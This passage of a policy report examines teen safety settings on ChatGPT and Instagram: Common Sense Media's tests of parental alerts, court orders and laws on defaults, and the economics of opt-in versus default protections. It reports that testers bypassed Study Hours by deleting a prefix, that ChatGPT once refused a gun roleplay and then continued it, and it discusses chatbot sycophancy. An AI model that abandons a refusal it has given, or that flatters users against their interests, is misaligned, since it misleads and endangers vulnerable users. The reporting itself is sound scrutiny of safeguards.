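| Account | Prompts | Prompts that psychiatrists judged to need a crisis resource | Alerts | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age 13, before the launch | 990 | 541 | 2 | Three hours and three days |
| Age 13, after the launch | 450 | 251 | 2 | Both within an hour |

On the ChatGPT account in the second row, the parent would have received one alert about suicide or self-harm and another about disordered eating, each within the hour of testing on that topic. The row therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT detected fewer than 1% of crises, because a parent needs to learn that a child is in danger, and 251 separate messages wouldn't help. However, neither alert gave the time of the conversation, and neither was repeated when the testers kept discussing the same subjects.

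The lack of alerts on the new accounts is stronger evidence of a problem. Common Sense Media thinks that alerts depend on how much sensitive conversation an account contains, rather than on how serious any one message is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework for a year could disclose a suicide plan without a parent being alerted. The test cannot confirm this explanation because the accounts differed in other ways. For example, the new accounts were free, while the one that produced alerts after the launch was paid.

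OpenAI announced its eating-disorder alerts on 18 August but did not launch them until 10 September, so earlier conversations about eating disorders could not have triggered one. Common Sense Media criticises OpenAI for not telling parents when the announced features became available.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI attributes at least part of the lack of alerts to a delay after accounts are linked. While reviewing a draft of the assessment, it told Common Sense Media that accounts have to be linked for about three hours before parents can receive alerts. It then added this to its help pages.

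In Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), an OpenAI representative said that the company uses this time to check the adult's identity, to avoid connecting a teen to "the wrong parent" or, "even worse, a bad actor." The representative added that linking is often much faster. OpenAI said it had committed to sending alerts within an hour once accounts are linked. The set-up steps do not ask the adult to prove that they are the parent, and OpenAI did not say how it checks.

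The delay could explain why some accounts produced no alerts. Common Sense Media rechecked its records and found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stands by its conclusion, and Fowler says alerts also failed well after the delay had passed.

The strength of the evidence depends on how many accounts had been linked for more than three hours and how serious the conversations on those accounts were. Common Sense Media does not give the number. Ten such accounts would mean the alerts have a serious fault, while the failures could be less typical if there were only two. Either way, a worried parent who links accounts in the middle of a crisis may get no alerts when they are most needed.

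According to Tech Times UK, OpenAI also objected that much of the testing took place before its family controls had fully launched. Roughly half the prompts were tested before then, but Common Sense Media reports the two periods separately, and the later results also include failures.

### Limits that teenagers can get round

ChatGPT applies a parent's Study Hours setting by putting "@study" in front of each message. A teenager can delete that text once in a chat and send the message to ordinary ChatGPT, without opening a menu or confirming anything. When the testers did this, ChatGPT completed every assignment.

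OpenAI's help pages accurately say that Study Hours sets how new chats start. Some teenagers will leave the prefix in place because they want to learn or don't think of deleting it. The testers were looking for a way around the setting, so their results don't show how many ordinary students would find one, though students with homework due in 15 minutes have an obvious reason to try.

The homework reminder was also weak. With Study Mode off, it appeared in 91% of the 80 test runs, but ChatGPT did the assignment in every run. Before the launch, ChatGPT had completed about 80% of the same assignments, so it became more likely to do homework for these accounts. However, the testers always continued past the reminder, and some real students might have accepted its suggestion.

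Quiet Hours worked better. ChatGPT shut down for the period the parent had chosen, and the testers could not get back in by deleting anything. However, they could regain access by changing the device's time zone to one where the local time was outside the scheduled hours.

The testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts after the launch, each in a single chat of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions with close to 400 prompts spread over several chats. ChatGPT's reminders seem to depend on the length of one chat rather than the time spent in the app, just as Instagram's original reminder was based on a single visit. A teenager who starts a new chat for every question could use ChatGPT all evening without seeing a reminder.

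### Answers in a crisis

ChatGPT can refer a teenager to sources of help even without an alert. Common Sense Media ran the same 390 mental health prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds before and after the launch. Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that responses to 201 of the prompts should include a crisis resource.

| What the reply to those 201 prompts included | Before the launch | After the launch |
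| --- | --- | --- |
| The name of a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referral to a specific type of health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any hotline, professional or general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The three-point drop in replies with any resource amounts to about six prompts and could easily be chance, since a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. The ten-point drop in replies naming a hotline is harder to dismiss as chance, and it was concentrated in certain subjects. The share of replies naming a hotline fell from 63% before the launch to 3% afterwards for prompts about depression, and from 88% to 77% for prompts about suicide and self-harm.

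Replies also became about half as long, which can make them easier to take in during a crisis, but they used harder words. The average reading level on the matched prompts rose from about eighth grade to about tenth. ChatGPT also asked far fewer follow-up questions, such as whether the teenager felt faint. The share of crisis replies containing a question fell from almost all before the launch to 13% afterwards.

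Experts who reviewed the replies still judged much of the advice clinically sound. ChatGPT refused every direct request for romantic or sexual roleplay, before and after the launch. It was less consistent about violence, and in one case refused to roleplay a scene with a gun but then continued the scene.

These results don't show that the teen mode caused the changes. OpenAI may have altered the underlying model between July and late September, in which case adults' replies could have changed too. Running the same prompts on adult accounts in both periods would have helped separate the two explanations. The testers also tested only English-language text chats from one part of California and did not calculate how often reviewers agreed on a score.

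The comparison also can't show how much safer a teenager is in the teen mode than in the adult version, because ChatGPT already had some protections for teenagers in July. It measures the change between two versions for teenagers.

### The audit of Instagram's tools

Child safety groups published a similar test of Instagram's teen tools a year earlier, in September 2025. Their report, *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*, covered 47 safety features that Meta had announced over more than a decade. The groups judged only eight fully effective, and the others had flaws, did little or no longer existed, according to a Reuters story in Daily Sabah, *Teens still at risk on Instagram despite safety features* (2025).

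Arturo Béjar, the former Meta director who later testified about the break reminder, had given tips that features were flawed. Laura Edelson, a professor at Northeastern University, oversaw a review of the findings, and researchers at the university corroborated them.

A filter for bullying messages did not react to the phrases Meta had used to advertise it. A feature meant to steer teenagers away from a long series of self-harm posts never appeared. The researchers easily got around Instagram's blocks on searches for self-harm content.

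Two of the groups behind the report were founded by parents who blame social media for their children's deaths, so they had a strong interest in the result. But Reuters reproduced some of the findings. Instagram had blocked searches for "skinny thighs", a phrase used by accounts that promote eating disorders. When Reuters searched for "skinnythighs" from a teen test account, it found anorexia-related posts.

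Meta said the report was misleading and misrepresented how the tools work. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said teenagers with the protections saw less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. That could be true even if most of the 47 features had flaws, because a filter that misses some material can still remove a lot of it. The count also weights every feature equally, although a default that hides thousands of posts matters more than an old tool that few people used.

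Quiet Mode and the requirement that parents approve changes to a child's settings were among the features that worked, and both follow simple rules. The search blocks, bullying filter and self-harm feature that failed had to recognise harmful material in many forms. ChatGPT's parental alerts face the same difficulty, since teenagers can describe a crisis in many ways.

Tools that recognise content also need regular maintenance. Internal documents seen by Reuters show that Meta's safety staff warned that the company was not maintaining its automated systems for detecting eating-disorder and self-harm content. As a result, it could not reliably avoid recommending such material to teenagers. Staff also acknowledged delays in updating the list of search terms that child predators might use. Stone said Meta had since fixed the search problem by combining a newly automated system with human input.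 Without maintenance, a filter can become less effective while teenagers' settings still show it as on.

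## What do laws and settlements require of default settings?

Several laws and court orders now determine which protections are on by default for teenagers, but almost none would require a company to publish how many people have a setting on. The strictest apply to social media. Under a court judgment of August 2026, Meta must limit teenagers to two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook and block both apps overnight, unless a parent agrees otherwise. Rules written for AI chatbots mostly prohibit some kinds of content or require reminders.

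| Rule | Whom it binds | AI chatbots | Main approach | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta consent judgment | Meta, in the US | Binds no other company's chatbot | Locked defaults | In force since 27 August; main product changes due by late February 2027 |
| New Mexico order | Meta, for accounts in New Mexico | Covers Meta's | Locked defaults and bans | Issued on 6 August; Meta has said it will appeal |
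| UK Children's Code | Online services that children are likely to use | Covers those that children are likely to use | Protective defaults for privacy | In force |
| EU guidelines on minors | Online platforms open to minors | Cover chatbots built into those platforms | Protective defaults | Advisory; published in July 2025 |
| Australian online safety codes | Online services in Australia | Cover AI companions | Age checks | AI companion rules in effect since March 2026 |
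| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Covers them | Reminders on by default; yearly reports | In force since January 2026; first reports due in July 2027 |
| Federal CHATBOT Act | AI companies, if it passes | Would cover them | Parental tools | Introduced in the Senate |

### Locked defaults at Meta

A consent judgment is a settlement that a court adopts as an order it can enforce. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed the Meta judgment on 26 August 2026, and it took effect the next day, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). Some official summaries call the settlement "proposed" because the states published them before she signed. WNYC's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* reports that she approved it within hours of the filing. Meta denied the states' allegations and any liability.

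The judgment requires Meta to give every teenager a two-hour daily limit across Instagram and Facebook combined. Meta must also block both apps between midnight and 6 a.m. and hide like counts on posts. Teenagers can't loosen these restrictions without a supervising parent, so all three are locked defaults. The California Attorney General's Office's press release, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), describes the rule on likes as a ban, but PPC Land's account of the agreement indicates that a parent can restore the counts.

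Messaging, time in the settings menu and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count toward the two-hour limit. A teenager could scroll through short videos for two hours, message friends for another hour and then watch a 25-minute video without exceeding it. Messaging also stays available during the overnight block.

When a parent loosens the daily limit, Meta has to ask whether the change should last for today only, one week, 30 days, or until someone changes it back. After a temporary change, the limit returns automatically, so nobody has to remember to restore it. That could matter a lot, since some people in Allcott and colleagues' search engine experiment forgot to switch back.

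The legal newspaper Daily Journal reported that Gonzalez Rogers asked how the restrictions would apply to teenagers whose parents are unwilling or unable to monitor their accounts. A locked limit stays on for these teenagers because nobody can lift it, while an opt-in parental control would stay off.

As with the earlier Teen Account restrictions, some parents may set up supervision only to loosen the limit.

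### Break reminders and optional settings at Meta

Meta must interrupt teenagers by default after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day, and show a notice after any 15 minutes of continuous use. The 60- and 90-minute pauses depend on total use that day, so unlike Instagram's original reminder, which timed single visits, they should also reach teenagers who open the app often for a few minutes at a time.

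The pauses must become longer or more prominent as use continues. Meta must also give an independent auditor data on how well the pauses work, with separate results for teenagers who average at least 60 minutes a day and those who average at least 90. An average across all teenagers could hide a failure among the heaviest users, as with the overdraft rule.

Autoplay and the personalised feed can keep people scrolling, and both are on by default. Autoplay starts the next video by itself, and the feed chooses posts that the app predicts will interest the user. Meta must let teenagers turn off autoplay with a setting they can reach in three taps or swipes and see without scrolling. A parent can require autoplay to stay off.

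Meta has to offer teenagers a chronological feed of accounts they follow as an alternative to the personalised feed. It must make the offer within 10 days of identifying a new teenage account and repeat it every 90 days, unless the teenager turns the reminders off. The prompt can't preselect or favour either answer. This resembles an active choice, but a teenager who never answers presumably keeps the personalised feed. Ofcom's trial of prompts suggests that some teenagers won't take in what they are being offered, although repeating the offer should help.

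*Time limits and a midnight cutoff* (Ortutay and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that, according to Meta, adults can use versions of some new controls, such as daily time-limit reminders, but can't opt into the whole set of teen restrictions. An adult who wants the same protection would have to turn on the available controls one at a time.

Many US teenagers may not have seen these changes by early December 2026. Meta has until late December to introduce the pauses and the chronological feed. *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement with Meta*, from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, gives a range of four to six months for the teen protections as a whole, and that range ends in late February 2027.

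The daily limit and overnight block last for five years. They become stricter and can last for the full ten-year term if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all come under equivalent rules. Teenagers would then get 60 minutes a day on each Meta app, up to two hours in total, and the overnight block would run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. This condition can also cover a new competitor if enough teenagers use it. The agreement excludes products that are mainly AI chatbots, so the stricter phase doesn't depend on OpenAI adopting any limits.

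### Who gets the teen defaults?

A locked default protects only those teenagers whom the company identifies as teenagers, so the judgment also sets targets for age checks. Within one year, a commercial age-checking method may classify no more than 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds as adults, and no more than 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds. If Meta builds its own method, the first-year limits are 14% and 7%, falling to 10% and 5% in the second year.

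These limits are hard to compare with the 12% of minors that OpenAI's software had at times classified as adults, because that figure combined all under-18s, while Meta's targets separate older and younger teenagers. Accredited outside testers must also check Meta's methods every year, but a method could pass and still do worse on teenagers who are trying to look like adults.

The judgment also changes how Meta must treat users whose age it doesn't know. For the first 14 days, a new user who claims to be an adult gets the teen protections against contact from suspicious adults and on recommended content. If Meta still hasn't assessed the user's age by then, it must treat them as a teenager. Anyone who refuses a further check triggered by Meta's monitoring also gets a teen account.

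A 14-year-old who tells Meta she is 25 gets a teen account after two weeks if the company hasn't assessed her age. On ChatGPT, she stays in the adult version unless the age prediction software flags her as a minor. Meta's rule protects more of the teenagers whose age is uncertain, but it also puts more adults under teen limits until they complete an age check.

### The New Mexico order

New Mexico judge Bryan Biedscheid had already issued a separate order against Meta on 6 August. In New Mexico Courts' *Final FOFCOL and Judgment of the Court* (2026), he found that Instagram and Facebook were a public nuisance, a legal term for something that interferes with rights shared by the whole community. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for prevention and treatment, and to change its products for five years.

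Biedscheid relied heavily on locked defaults. Instagram accounts for under-18s must start private, and Facebook must by default limit a minor's friends to other minors. Like counts must start hidden. Changing these settings requires a parent's consent, although a minor who proves legal independence can change the account settings without it. Meta can't weaken the required protections during the five years unless the state or the court agrees.

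The order limits under-18s to 90 hours a month across Instagram and Facebook, and parents cannot raise the limit. That averages about three hours a day, but because the limit is monthly, a teenager could use the apps for nine hours a day for ten days and then have no time left until the next month. Meta's nationwide limit would interrupt the same teenager on the first day.

Biedscheid refused to order changes to autoplay, infinite scroll or the recommendation algorithms, although he agreed that these features contribute to harmful use. He thought restricting Meta alone could damage its business while competitors kept the same features. He also saw a likely conflict with the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and with Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. Instead, Meta must show New Mexico teenagers a weekly banner linking to safety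 information, and show new teenage users a daily information screen for 30 days. These measures may make teenagers more aware of optional tools, but they still have to turn them on.

The order deals directly with AI chatbots, unlike the main terms of the nationwide judgment. Meta must prevent under-18s in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. It must also stop adults from using them to simulate or discuss such an interaction with a minor. Neither restriction can be turned off, even by a parent.

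Biedscheid pointed out that Meta seemed surprised that people didn't use its chatbots as instructed, even though it had argued at length that teenagers get around its safety tools. He considered misuse of a chatbot foreseeable. His order binds only Meta, but the same reasoning could apply to other chatbot makers.

Biedscheid wrote that his orders apply to Facebook and Instagram but not to WhatsApp, which also offers Meta AI. The chatbot ban may therefore not cover teenagers who use the assistant in WhatsApp, although Meta says its own rules prohibit romantic chats with teenagers.

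It may be a while before any of this happens. PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that the order sets no deadline for introducing the features and that Meta said it would appeal. PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026) explains that an appeal would pause the five-year period if Meta posted a bond.

### Protective defaults in Britain and the EU

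Britain's Children's Code, which the country's data protection regulator issued in 2020, covers online services that under-18s are likely to use. The code can cover a general chatbot even if its maker didn't design it for children. Its seventh standard requires settings to be "high privacy" by default, unless the company can show a compelling reason for a different default, taking account of the child's best interests.

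This standard matters most for the settings that supply data. If a chatbot offers a British 15-year-old a switch that allows training on her chats, the switch should probably be off by default under the standard unless the company has such a reason. Memory is a harder case, since a company could argue that remembering past chats is part of the service the child asked for. The standard governs where a setting starts and doesn't generally require a parent's permission to change it, so the default isn't locked.

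The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines cover product design in more detail. They explain how platforms can meet Article 28 of the Digital Services Act, which requires them to give minors a high level of privacy, safety and security. The guidelines recommend that minors' accounts be private by default, with autoplay and push notifications off by default. They also recommend that platforms not activate built-in chatbots automatically or push minors to use them. This recommendation fits Meta AI inside Instagram better than a separate chatbot, which may not count as an online platform.

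Companies don't have to follow the guidelines, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform complies with Article 28, which is binding. According to PPC Land, the Commission reached a preliminary view in July 2026 that Instagram and Facebook break the Digital Services Act through addictive design, naming autoplay, infinite scroll, push notifications and recommendations. These overlap with the features that the two American rulings largely left alone. Meta can respond before the Commission makes a final decision, and the preliminary finding doesn't impose a fine.

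### Rules written for chatbots

California's SB 243, passed in 2025, covers companion chatbots. Its definition is broad enough that a general assistant might count if it can meet someone's social needs over repeated conversations. If the operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default show a reminder at least every three hours of continuing interaction. The reminder must say that the chatbot isn't human and tell the user to take a break. The operator must also take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors.

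Because SB 243 sets a three-hour interval for reminders, a teenager who uses a chatbot for two hours every night would never have to see one. The wording also leaves room for dispute over what counts as a continuing interaction. Common Sense Media's testers saw no break reminders on ChatGPT in three-hour sessions spread over several chats. SB 243 would require a reminder in those sessions only if ChatGPT is a companion chatbot and the separate chats form one interaction.

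Australia relies more on age checks than on settings. In 2025, its online safety regulator registered industry codes that cover AI companions capable of sexual conversations or of encouraging self-harm. Since March 2026, these services have had to keep such material from children, which in practice can mean checking a user's age before allowing it. An adult who doesn't complete the check may get the restricted version, much like an adult in ChatGPT's teen mode.

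In the United States, the proposed federal CHATBOT Act (Senate bill 4407) would rely more on parents. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, objects that it would impose one federal model of parental involvement on every family with a teenager who uses AI. Mullin writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that often opposes such mandates. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, supporters would have to introduce it again.

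### The state suits against OpenAI

At least ten states have sued OpenAI under laws that mostly concern what a company tells its customers. Florida sued in June 2026. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits on 14 October, using the same outside lawyers and many identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Oregon followed on 17 November (Nair, 2026, *Oregon is suing OpenAI over teen safety*). The descriptions below are the states' allegations, not findings by a court.

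The main allegation is that OpenAI made unfounded claims, including to parents, that its products were safe. The October complaints allege that several measures created a false appearance of safety, citing the ages OpenAI gave for its app (12 and over or 13 and over) and some guardrails that they say are easy to get round. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent and doing too little to identify which users are children.

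In response to the October suits, OpenAI acknowledged that "no system can be perfect" and pointed to its parental controls and break reminders, according to an Al Jazeera report cited by Nair. Figures on how many families use these tools would make the defence stronger. Oregon argues in its complaint that the alerts may never reach a parent because linking accounts is optional.

A plaintiff suing over misleading claims doesn't have to show that the law required a particular default. A company could lawfully offer a protection as an opt-in setting and still mislead parents by implying that it covers every child. Similarly, a New Mexico jury found in March 2026 that Meta had violated the state's unfair practices law 75,000 times and imposed $5,000 for each violation, or $375 million, before Biedscheid ordered any changes to Meta's settings. That verdict can't establish whether OpenAI misled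 anyone.

### Which rules would make a company publish uptake?

None of the rules in the table clearly requires a company to publish the share of users who have a setting turned on. The Meta judgment produces the most relevant data, but that data goes to the auditor and a committee of up to six state attorneys general. The auditor can examine Meta's raw data and internal documents, and Meta must write a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds. But the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents are unlikely to see the figures, according to Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, quoted in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026).

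The judgment also prohibits Meta from making false or misleading statements about its safety features. This could discourage the company from advertising a retention rate above 90% for a tool that fewer than 2% of teenagers use, though Meta could also comply by publishing neither number.

New Mexico's order is more open. Meta must file a progress report with the court every 30 June and 31 December, and Biedscheid required it to place the report in the case file for transparency. The reports must cover Meta's compliance but need not cover how people use the settings. Meta could accurately report that like counts start hidden on every teenager's account without saying how many parents had restored them. The order also requires Meta to keep its existing data tools open to qualified researchers. University review boards, not Meta, decide who qualifies. Researchers could use these tools to measure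 uptake only if the tools included data on settings.

From July 2027, SB 243 requires chatbot operators to report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service, and requires a state office to publish the data. The data won't include how many users in crisis the chatbots failed to refer, or how many teenagers have a parent who receives alerts. A company with better detection could also report more referrals than one whose chatbot misses most crises.

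An earlier California law, SB 976 of 2024, comes closest to requiring companies to publish how many people use safety settings. It requires companies with personalised feeds to disclose every year how many minors use their service and how many have the law's protective controls on or off. These figures would show the share of minors using the controls, at least among those the company had identified as minors. A federal judge blocked the disclosure requirement at the end of 2024, before any company had to report. The law also doesn't cover chatbots without such a feed.

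Lawsuits can also reveal figures that no rule requires a company to publish. The 1.8% figure for Instagram's break reminder became public because the states took Meta to trial. If one of the suits against OpenAI goes to trial, the plaintiffs' lawyers could ask for the number of linked accounts and show it to a jury. A settlement could keep the number private, and Meta settled less than ten days after its trial began.

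## Is safety that must be switched on meaningful?

An opt-in setting can do a lot of good if most of the harm falls on a few people and those people turn it on. If the people who turn it on are no more at risk than anyone else, a setting that only 2% of people use prevents very little harm, however well it works. Turning it on for everyone prevents more harm but also bothers people who never needed it. Much of the argument about these settings is about whether families or companies should do the work of keeping people safe.

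### Good tools and free choice

Ambrose (2026) of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that parents should decide how a child uses a chatbot, because what harms one child may be valuable to another. Ambrose wants companies to offer time limits, privacy settings and content filters that parents can easily find and understand, but opposes government time limits and age checks for all users.

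The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026) cares more about users' control over their accounts. It says time limits, blackout hours and scheduled pauses are useful and should be available to people of all ages. But it objects to the Meta settlement because Meta must impose them on teenagers and on adults who decline an age check. Teenagers must link to a parent to loosen the limits, and the parent can then see the usernames of everyone they exchange messages with. The settlement also sets no cap on how many adults Meta's age checks may mistake for teenagers.

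EFF doesn't want the government to impose parental control either. Mullin objects that the CHATBOT Act would make every AI company offer parents a full record of a teenager's conversations, which hackers or an abusive relative could also obtain. He argues that families who want such a system should be free to choose a company that offers one.

Relying on parental controls is a problem because few parents use them. On Snapchat, under 1% of teenagers had a linked parent in early 2024. Emily Cherkin, a parent quoted in Consumer Reports' *How to Use ChatGPT's Parental Controls*, objects that such controls make parents deal with a product's risks, when the company should have built a safer product.

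Ambrose proposes letting parents mark a device as a child's once and requiring apps and websites with age-restricted content to check for that mark. This would save parents from linking accounts in every app, but the mark is also opt-in, so it would do nothing for a child whose parents never set it. Ambrose also supports rules that make chatbots refer children with suicidal thoughts to sources of help, which would apply whether or not parents had changed any settings.

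EFF's worry about age checks applies mainly to protections that cover only teenagers, because a company can't restrict teenagers without working out which users are teenagers. It could turn on a break reminder for everyone, and let anyone turn it off, without checking ages.

### Protection that starts on

Arturo Béjar, the former Meta engineering director, told the jury in Oakland that "a safety tool has to be on by default," according to Ortutay. He compared Instagram's opt-in break reminder to an airbag that drivers have to turn on every time they get in the car. In his experience building settings, very few people turn them on.

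The comparison to airbags fits crisis alerts better than break reminders. Drivers don't notice an airbag until they crash, and it works without their help. A crisis alert is similar, since most users will never trigger one. A break reminder interrupts people who are in no danger, and it works only if they take the break.

Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* criticises the bill for starting every family control at its most protective setting. It warns that the bill would write one product design into law as if it suited every chatbot. According to the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), a teenager would need a parent's consent to open an account, and the account would stay at the most protective settings unless it was connected to a family account. A 17-year-old whose parent consented but never set up a family account therefore could not loosen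 any of those settings.

A default can also enrol people without helping them. *Some Middle School Students Want Behavior Commitment Devices* describes a study that offered pupils a tool for committing in advance to better behaviour. Take-up was 17 percentage points higher when pupils had to opt out than when they had to opt in, but using the tool didn't change their behaviour.

In another case, people did respond to something they hadn't chosen. Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues (2020), in *Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior*, studied a randomised trial at an electricity company in Sacramento, California. The company invited some households to join a plan that charged more at peak times, and enrolled others automatically but let them opt out. About 20% of the first group joined, while over 90% of the second group stayed. This means more than 70% of households would stay on the plan if enrolled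 but wouldn't join if invited. These passive households still cut their peak use, by about half as much as those who joined by choice.

If each household that chose the plan saved one unit of electricity, the opt-in offer would save 20 units per 100 households. The default would save about 55 units, with 20 from the willing households and 35 from 70 passive ones. Households on the plan paid more if they didn't respond, but swiping away a break reminder costs nothing, so a default reminder may do less for passive users than the electricity plan did.

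Béjar doesn't think a default is enough. He also wants reminders that are harder to dismiss, and someone other than Meta to measure how much harm young people experience.

### Changing the design

Some campaigners think arguing about settings distracts from the product itself. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, a litigation and advocacy group, told Bansal and Hendrix, "We shouldn't have to rely on parents policing their kids." She wants companies to remove features that keep children from leaving. Haley Hinkle of the campaign group Fairplay said that by asking the court to approve the settlement, Meta had admitted that law enforcers can regulate its design.

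The children's rights group 5Rights similarly complains in its statement *Meta settles in landmark child safety trial* that autoplay and the personalised feed will still be on by default, so a child has to turn off the features that the group blames for the harm. For a chatbot, fixing the equivalent problem would mean stopping it from flattering users or pretending to have feelings, instead of giving parents a switch for each.

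Some users may want a feature that harms others. Ambrose argues that sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of telling people what they want to hear, is hard to define, and that one user may see flattery where another sees politeness. Ambrose also cites a study in *Science* in which people preferred sycophantic models.

That study supports the campaigners at least as well. By Ambrose's own account, people preferred the flattering models even when the advice was bad, so their preference doesn't show that the flattery was good for them. They would also have little reason to look for a switch that made the chatbot less pleasant. Offering a switch achieves little when nearly everyone agrees that something is harmful, such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm. Disagreement about tone or memory is harder to settle by design, because removing a feature takes it away from people who use it well.

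### Making people choose

A company can also set no default and ask users to choose. In the pension plan that Carroll and colleagues studied, 69% of new employees who had to state a choice were enrolled after three months. When employees were enrolled only if they signed up, enrollment took 30 months to reach that level.

To work out when asking is best, Carroll and colleagues built a model in which each worker has an ideal savings rate, *s*, but starts at the default rate, *d*. In every period the worker stays there, she loses

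κ × (s − d)²

where κ sets how much a given gap matters. She can end the loss by switching, but switching takes effort, and the effort varies from one period to the next. She also tends to put it off.

A default can do the most damage to workers whose needs are moderately different from it, because their losses are too small to make them act but add up over the years. Workers whose needs are far from the default lose so much that they switch quickly, and those whose needs are very close to it lose almost nothing. The best policy therefore depends on how much people procrastinate and how much their needs differ.

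| Tendency to put things off | Differences in what people need | Best policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak or moderate | Small | A default in the middle of the range |
| Weak | Large | A default towards one end, which makes people far from it switch at once |
| Moderate | Large | Active choice |
| Very strong | Any | Active choice |

The model assumes that people are better judges of what suits them than whoever sets the default. Carroll and colleagues think this is true of how much to save but not of which funds to buy, so they suggest asking employees to choose a savings rate and giving them a default for the funds. Similarly, a chatbot company could ask parents when their child should be asleep, but should not ask them how sensitive its self-harm detector should be.

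Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, show that the answer also depends on why people keep the default. In one company's pension data, the typical employee acted as if leaving the default cost about $2,000. If filling in the form really is that burdensome, making everyone do it is the worst policy, and the company should pick the default that the fewest people would leave. If employees have just forgotten, making them choose is only a small burden. At this company, making everyone choose was the better policy if the real cost was below about $160.

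Changing a chatbot setting takes a minute or two, so the real burden on users is probably small, which favours asking them to choose. The $160 threshold doesn't apply to chatbots, because much more money is at stake in a pension. Goldin and Reck also find that asking is less attractive if people choose badly, and many chatbot users misunderstand what the memory and training switches do.

People may also stop reading if companies ask too often. Ambrose compares chatbot warnings to cookie banners, which most people click through without reading. Active choice worked in the pension plan partly because the form came with others that new employees were legally required to return. Only 5% of them failed to hand in the pension form.

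Reminding people of an option does not have the same effect as requiring them to choose. Carroll and colleagues looked at a survey about retirement saving that researchers had mailed to 1,503 employees who weren't in their company's plan. Of the 123 who filled it in, 3.3% joined the plan within four months, compared with 3.7% of those who didn't reply. A chatbot that only mentions a safety setting may likewise have little effect on how many people turn it on.

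*Optimal Default Options* (Bernheim and Mueller Gastell, 2020) offers a rule of thumb for setting the default on a simple on/off switch. The company should start with the setting most people would choose, giving extra weight to those who find switching hardest. The rule holds approximately when switching takes little effort, even if people greatly exaggerate that effort. It assumes the company wants what its users want for themselves. If one person's choice also helps or harms others, the best default may be different.

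### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot has a million users, and 10,000 of them (1%) would suffer some harm this year. A safety tool prevents a tenth of the harms among people who have it on. If the tool is opt-in, 2% of users turn it on, compared with 90% who keep it on if it is the default. These numbers are invented, though the 2% is close to the uptake of Instagram's opt-in break reminder.

If the people who turn the tool on face the same risk as everyone else, the opt-in version covers 20,000 users and prevents 20 of the 200 harms they would otherwise suffer. The default version covers 900,000 users and prevents 900 harms.

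Now suppose that 20,000 high-risk users suffer most of the harm. The result then depends on what those users do.

| Share of harm that falls on the 20,000 | What they do | Harms prevented if opt-in | Harms prevented if on by default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% (the same risk as everyone else) | The same as everyone else | 20 | 900 |
| 50% | All have the tool on | 500 | 949 |
| 50% | None have the tool on | 10 | 459 |
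| 95% | All have the tool on | 950 | 995 |
| 95% | None have the tool on | 1 | 46 |

Opt-in does nearly as well as a default only in the fourth row, where almost all the harm falls on a small group and everyone in that group turns the tool on. Both versions fail in the last row, because the people in danger leave the tool off or turn it off. Something similar happened with American overdraft fees, where the heaviest overdrafters were the most likely to give up protection from the fees.

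There is evidence for several of these rows. Fowlie and colleagues found almost no link between how much a household stood to save on the new electricity plan and whether it joined, which is closest to the first row. Bright and colleagues found that people who had encountered harmful content were more likely to use safety tools, which points towards the second. *Who is a Passive Saver Under Opt-in and Auto-Enrollment?* reports that automatic pension enrolment increased saving mainly among people with low financial literacy. If chatbot users are similar, an opt-in tool may miss the people who understand the risks least.

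Making the tool stronger can't easily make up for low uptake. With typical users, even a perfect opt-in tool would prevent only 200 harms, compared with 900 for the weak tool on by default. If the weak tool worked half as well for people who wouldn't have chosen it, as in Sacramento, it would still prevent 460 harms when on by default, compared with 20 when opt-in. If it did nothing for those people, both versions would prevent 20, and the default would only add to the nuisance.

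To weigh that nuisance against the benefit, suppose each harm is as bad as losing 100 hours. A typical user has a 1% chance of harm each year, and the tool cuts that chance by a tenth, so having it on is worth 0.1 hours, or six minutes, a year. If the default takes up more than six minutes of a typical user's year, the nuisance outweighs the benefit.

For the high-risk users in the second row, who have a 25% chance of harm, the tool is worth two and a half hours a year. If it takes an hour a year from everyone who has it on, the opt-in version saves a net 30,000 hours, while the default version loses about 805,000. If it takes only a minute, the default saves a net 80,000 hours or so, compared with about 50,000 for the opt-in version. In practice, some of the people it annoys would turn it off, which would reduce the default's losses.

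### Crisis alerts

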